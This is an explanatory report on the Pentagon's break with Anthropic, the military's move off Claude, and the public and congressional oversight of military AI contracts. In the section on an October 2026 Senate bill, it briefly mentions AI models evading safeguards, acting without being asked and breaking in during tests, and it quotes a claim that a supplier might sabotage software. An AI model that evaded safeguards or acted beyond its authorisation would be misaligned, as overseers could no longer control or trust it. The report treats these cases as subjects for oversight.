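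The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the decision in Washington, which has now come. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed Lin's final ruling of August.

### One contractor under both rulings

The two courts disagree about whether the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic, but both rulings can take effect because they concern different designations. For example, a software company might sell the Pentagon a program for scheduling aircraft repairs. The program would run on a Pentagon network and use Claude to summarize mechanics' notes. The company might also run a Claude chatbot for a hotel chain and use Claude in a State Department project.

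The company has to replace Claude in the repair program despite Lin's ruling. She struck down the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 designation separately excludes Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors.

A company with military customers can keep using Anthropic for a chatbot that answers questions about hotel rooms. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February would have made it choose between Anthropic and those customers, but Lin struck down that part of the announcement, and neither of the two laws at issue covers such a chatbot.

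The State Department project can also continue. Lin blocked the agencies she ruled against from carrying out Trump's ban, and the Pentagon's designation does not apply to the State Department. Officials there could still choose another model for ordinary reasons, such as price or quality.

The case is harder if the company's programmers use Claude to write code for the repair program but deliver a product that doesn't include Claude. The chief information officer's order applied to all contracts with the defense industry. The rules for section 3252, however, exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally, and it isn't clear whether a similar limit applies to the designation still in force. Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" about products containing work done with Anthropic's help. A cautious company would probably have its programmers switch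 to another model, even if the law does not require it.

### What became of the July 2025 agreement

The Pentagon has not publicly explained what happened to Anthropic's original agreement. Clearinghouse writes that the Department canceled its contracts with the company after the March designation, but the government argued in the California case that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Lin accepted this in August and attributed it to her injunction, which had kept the earlier situation in place. The agreement probably still existed in the summer of 2026, since the government's own position in court is better evidence than Clearinghouse's later summary.

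A designation excludes a supplier from purchases, but ending an existing agreement takes a separate decision. Even if nobody has formally ended Anthropic's two-year agreement, it is probably worth little now. The Pentagon does not have to spend more than the roughly $2 million it initially committed, and Anthropic cannot receive a follow-on production award while the Department excludes its products.

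The company expected much larger losses elsewhere. It estimated to Lin that the government's measures, if all took effect, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and that its total loss for 2026 would be "multiple billions of dollars". The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

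### Replacing Claude

The military kept using Claude after the designation. In late March it was still using the model, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Part of the delay in replacing Claude was unavoidable, because a substitute needs its own security tests and authorization, and users then have to check that instructions written for Claude still work with another company's model.

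On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day limit, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, Vincent reported. Michael did not explain what he was counting. He could have meant 90 percent of users, with a few difficult systems still depending on Claude, or most of the systems, with a large one still to move. The last tenth of a migration is often the hardest because staff tend to move the simplest work first.

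On 26 October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cited a BBC report that the military was relying more on OpenAI's models, and other reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The two reports they linked about those struggles are from March, so they are weak evidence of the situation in the autumn. Michael's account is more recent, but he had helped decide to remove Anthropic and had reason to present the transition as a success.

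The removal may also have had exceptions. Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Around the same time, White House officials were discussing further work with the company. Lin thought this contact was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But officials may have accepted the risk only for finding security flaws, because they considered the model unusually good at it.

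### Dependence on one supplier

The Iran campaign began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation, so the military went to war using a product whose supplier he had just called a national security risk. In late March a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told Lin's court that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" so that it failed to work as the Department expected. Officials probably did not expect this to happen soon, since they left Claude in a system that helped choose targets. They probably allowed six months for the phaseout because they had nothing ready to replace it.

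Michael has since come close to admitting this. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic, because any model can fall behind its competitors.

The July 2025 agreements had not prevented the Pentagon from depending on Claude. By February 2026 it had contracts with all four companies, but Claude was the model built into its classified work. A second supplier offers protection only after its model has passed security tests, been connected to the right data and become familiar to its users. The agreements made the other companies easier to bring in, and by May the Pentagon had signed up eight companies for classified networks, but it still needed months to move the work off Claude.

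Both sides of the argument about suppliers' power can also cite this episode. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in an institute statement that a company cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". His concern is reasonable, since a supplier with no competitor can demand almost anything. But the Pentagon had bought Claude with the two limits already in place. The Pentagon also ended the relationship itself, and its dependence on Claude made that decision slow to carry out.

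Using several models solves only part of the problem. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven platform, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT and Grok did not change that arrangement. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, starting with the systems that hold its data, and to accept the higher initial costs. They do not want it to stop buying commercial technology.

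Their proposal for public ownership would be expensive, and there is less reason to pay for it in office work, where a chatbot that drafts reports is relatively easy to replace. The case is stronger for Maven, where a single company's platform holds the military's sensor data and the tools for identifying targets from it.

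## What Congress and the public can check

Journalists obtained the most detailed public account of the July 2025 agreements by suing for it. The Pentagon's routine disclosures cover who received an award, how much it could be worth and when it began. Congress can demand more, but at least one senator says the Pentagon has refused to give her the details. As far as the public record shows, nobody outside the government and the companies has the complete signed text of any of the four agreements.

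### Spending notices

The Pentagon's award notices, and the databases that copy them, show how little money the Department had committed against the $200 million ceilings, but they show much less about the work. HigherGov's copy of the federal record had hardly changed by the end of March 2026, even though OpenAI's agreement had grown to cover classified networks and engineers inside military commands.

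Public records of these agreements are useful only if people read them. Five months after OpenAI's agreement with U.S. Cyber Command began, Poulson could find only one earlier discussion of it, a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company (*OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*). The agreement was in force on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services under the classified-network deal. Cyber Command is a military command, so the announcement was consistent with the agreement, but readers would not have learned about this second customer from it.

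The databases are also becoming harder to access. In late February 2026 the main federal procurement site began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, where they need a government login to see these agreements. The databases' accuracy is also uncertain. Poulson reports that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, inserted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI to expose a weakness. Lovelace says he told a federal inspector general in mid-2025, but the entries were still there in March 2026.

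In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, Toh and Ayoub (2026) point out that procurement databases don't show whether a supplier delivered a working product. The databases also omit classified contracts, and the government sometimes deletes entries. Between 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon removed entries for contracts covering drone and satellite surveillance and an intelligence-sharing system.

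### The lawsuit for the contracts

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency withholds them. The Intercept, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, requested the contracts in March 2026 and sued in New York in April. The request covered only final, signed contract documents, so the releases could not be expected to include the Pentagon's test results or its internal debates about the companies.

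By September the government had produced more than 400 pages of paperwork from the four 2025 agreements and later amendments. The public could see the clauses on information sharing, risk forecasting and company engineers in military commands for the first time. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and discloses this in its reports. Readers can check its quotations against the documents online.

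The government justified its redactions by citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information, as well as trade secrets and confidential business information that a company has given the government. A judge can read the redacted passages privately and order the government to release any that it withheld without good reason, but courts usually defer to the government on classified material.

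The hidden "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment might show whether the contract lets the company check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the other companies' classified-network documents and a corrected version of the OpenAI document that contained the disputed clause on refusals. It is unclear whether the government has since produced either. The dispute over that clause shows a weakness of this kind of disclosure, since outsiders cannot independently tell a signed contract from a draft that an agency released by mistake.

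The act also covers only records that a federal agency holds, not a company's internal files or information that nobody recorded. The military told the monitoring group Airwars that it could not determine whether specific strikes in 2024 had relied on machine learning, so a request for that information would probably fail even without redactions.

### What Congress receives

The July 2025 awards were too small to require advance notice to Congress, but a large follow-on production agreement would require it. Since 2025 the Department has had to tell the defense committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and to describe the weapon, the reason and the length of the waiver. That requirement would not cover a model that drafts reports or suggests targets to an officer.

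In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to provide, by 20 July, the full contract language for all eight companies on classified networks, including changes that either side had proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether the Department had offered other companies terms it did not offer Anthropic, whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and how the Department compares different companies' models on the same task. Warren complained that since her earlier letter in March, the Department had disclosed little beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

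It is unclear whether Hegseth answered. A single senator can't force him to. A committee can subpoena documents and Congress can withhold money, but both need majority support. Members of the defense committees may have learned more than the public from classified briefings, so Warren's complaint may not reflect what everyone in Congress knows.

Congress also does not routinely receive a list of the Pentagon's AI uses. Most federal agencies submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense is exempt, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI. President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI required the Pentagon to keep an inventory of "high-impact" uses but, according to Toh and Ayoub, did not require it to give that inventory to Congress. President Trump issued his own memorandum in June 2026.

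### The October 2026 Senate bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require AI suppliers to report regularly to the Pentagon on their security and their models' behavior. It would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

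These companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights. They would also have to report suspected thefts or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. The break-ins during tests that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably count as such cases.

| Duty | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
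| Issue the reporting rules | Secretary of Defense | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| Certify that earlier reports are still accurate and complete | Company | At least every 90 days |
| Report a national security incident, such as theft of model weights | Company | 72 hours after discovery |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior | Company | 7 days after finding that it is material |
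| Follow the Pentagon's new guidance | Company | Voluntary |

The seven-day limit starts only when a company concludes that a problem is material, so a slow decision delays the report. If engineers saw a model evade a safeguard on 1 March but the company did not conclude until 20 March that the problem was material, its report would be due on 27 March. The regulations could reduce this delay by defining "material" or by limiting how long a company may take to decide.

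The bill's $100 million threshold could also be hard to apply to the July 2025 agreements. Each agreement exceeds it if the ceiling counts, but none comes close if only committed money counts. Later agreements could bring the same companies under the bill anyway.

Banks argued that the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". Gillibrand warned that the Department was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The reporting rules fit Banks's aim better, because they require companies to report to the Pentagon. The provisions Vincent describes do not require the Pentagon to tell Congress or the public how it uses the models. They would still improve on the risk forecasts in the 2025 agreements, since a company would have to disclose specific incidents and keep certifying that its account was complete.

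The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again. Lawmakers often attach such measures to the annual defense authorization act, but it is unclear whether they will do so for fiscal 2027.

The act for fiscal 2026 already addresses some of the same issues. It directs the Department to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers, including protections against insider threats, and to set up a team to assess the models it uses. The Senate committee's report on the act also called for an audit of the Pentagon's testing office.

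### The Government Accountability Office

GAO can examine internal records and interview officials, which journalists can rarely do. It has published several reviews of the Pentagon's AI and purchasing, but none appears to examine the July 2025 agreements.

GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) is the most relevant report because it covers the type of agreement CDAO used. The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal 2024 but does not know how many of them led directly to production. It tracks production work awarded through another agreement of the same type, but does not systematically track work that moves to a standard contract. If OpenAI's prototype led to a standard contract, the Pentagon's data might not link it to the prototype. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to start tracking these cases.

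GAO also found that 10 of 18 weapon programs using prototype agreements planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Production involves larger sums, and officials said standard contracts could show them more about a company's costs and reduce the risk of overpaying.

In October 2026 GAO reported on the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. By February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That month the Department was amending OpenAI's agreement and giving Anthropic an ultimatum.

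An earlier GAO review examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon. GAO recommended that each agency require officials to collect and share lessons from such purchases, and all four agreed. GAO can't order an agency to carry out its recommendations.

GAO's right to see the companies' own records is less certain. The legal threshold for audit access is $5 million, so access may depend on whether the July 2025 agreements count as $200 million or $2 million deals. No published clause settles the question.

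### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a series of embarrassing and sometimes deadly weapons failures. The office oversees operational testing, in which military users try a system under realistic conditions, and assesses the system independently of the officials buying it. Such testing could show how officers use a model's advice and how often they catch its mistakes.

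On 27 May 2025, less than three weeks before OpenAI's award, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, to cut staff and drop any function not required by law. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* puts the loss at more than half of the staff and reports that the office removed 99 programs from its oversight list.

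GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its 2025 list. Staff told GAO they had to take on more programs, some in fields they did not know well. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure workspace it needs for classified programs.

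No publicly known rule requires an AI model bought as a prototype to pass this office's tests. The office's main legal duties concern major defense acquisition programs, the Pentagon's largest weapon purchases. It can also oversee smaller programs, but GAO asked whether Congress needs to set explicit rules to make sure it does. The July 2025 agreements are small compared with those major programs and do not themselves buy a weapon, so they probably fall outside the office's oversight unless it chooses to include them.

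The type of agreement does not determine whether testing is required, because the Pentagon can use a prototype agreement within a major program that must undergo testing. The office could also test a language model as part of a larger system. Toh and Ayoub write that the office's list has included software with extensive AI, such as the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System.

But the office has had trouble covering even fast-moving weapon programs. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the "middle tier", a streamlined route for developing and fielding equipment within about five years. By February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such programs were on its list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff worried that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid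 some tests.

The public is also losing access to the results. The office published an annual report in March 2026, but by August the Pentagon had removed the annual reports from the website. Lawmakers objected in a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) released. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that public release was ending. The law still requires an annual report, so Congress may still receive information that the public no longer gets. The office also updates its oversight list weekly for people with military ID cards, but in July 2026 the public version was seven weeks old.

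### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* is the main public source for the limits on classified use of its models. It quotes clauses from the agreement, so outsiders could compare them with the company's summary and see where the summary went further. OpenAI announced stricter terms on surveillance within days of publishing the clauses, amid widespread criticism.

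But OpenAI chose which clauses to quote, and it did not give The Intercept the full contract. Google and xAI have published no comparable excerpts. The Pentagon could also object if a company disclosed more, particularly about classified work.

Anthropic's lawsuits have revealed more than any company's announcement. They made public Under Secretary Emil Michael's risk memo and his emails with Anthropic's chief executive, and each side could challenge the other's account before a judge. Court records provide this kind of detail only when a relationship breaks down, so they show very little about Google or xAI.

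Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that contracts are increasingly setting the rules for military AI instead of laws and regulations. According to the university, she doubts that this "regulation by contract" can properly govern surveillance or autonomous weapons. Secrecy makes the problem worse because the public cannot read most of these contracts, while anyone can read a statute and ask a legislator to change it.

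### The dispute over secrecy and speed

Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, argue that the Pentagon has adopted AI much faster than anyone has built ways to check it. They draw on legal scholar Ashley Deeks's idea of a "double black box", in which people struggle to explain an AI system's output and national security secrecy hides how officials use it. They add a third layer, the commercial secrecy of the companies that own the technology, which can keep information from the Pentagon as well as the public. For example, a supplier may refuse to share what the Department needs for its own tests.

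They accept that some information, such as intelligence sources, is too sensitive to publish. They want the Pentagon to release unclassified summaries of how it uses AI, whether it has tested each system adequately and what contractors do. They also want it to negotiate enough access to commercial systems to audit them, and they want the testing office to stay independent and keep publishing its annual reports.

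CDAO makes the opposite case on its website, where it promises to overcome "bureaucratic inertia" by quickly adapting private companies' AI and "taking calculated risks". Andrew Mapes, its acting deputy head, said CDAO's move into the research and engineering office had helped it work much faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts had warned that the move could sideline the Pentagon's AI work. Hegseth considers the Department's purchasing "unacceptably slow". The Pentagon argues that the cuts to the testing office will save money.

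The evidence supports the Brennan Center on disclosure. The public learned the main terms of the 2025 agreements through a lawsuit, more than a year after the awards, and still has no official test results. The evidence that weak oversight has already produced bad AI is less direct. Toh and Ayoub cite a Bloomberg report that Maven's image recognition identified tanks about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, while soldiers managed 84 percent. But that report dates from 2024 and concerns computer vision, so it is weak evidence about the four companies' language models.

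The Pentagon is right that other transactions can be quick, as the two amendments to OpenAI's agreement in February 2026 show. Speed does not justify secrecy, because publishing a signed contract would not have delayed it. Security testing did contribute to ChatGPT's late arrival on GenAI.mil. Skipping such tests would save time but expose users to more risk.

Cutting the testing office's staff reduces its payroll, but weak testing can cost far more. The Army chose Microsoft to adapt a commercial augmented-reality headset for soldiers and signed a production agreement that GAO values at up to $21.9 billion. The July 2025 agreements could lead to production agreements under the same legal authority. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would accept the headset. By 2023 the program had cost about $1.5 billion,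 and most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment, according to Toh and Ayoub. This is only one case, and a headset is a very different product from a chatbot.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for military operations and detailed test results, since an adversary who knew which inputs fool a model could use them. It is much weaker for contract terms. OpenAI published some of its contract terms with no public sign of harm to security, while the government blacked out large parts of the same agreement. The Pentagon could also publish overall accuracy scores for the office tasks on GenAI.mil without revealing which questions the models got wrong.
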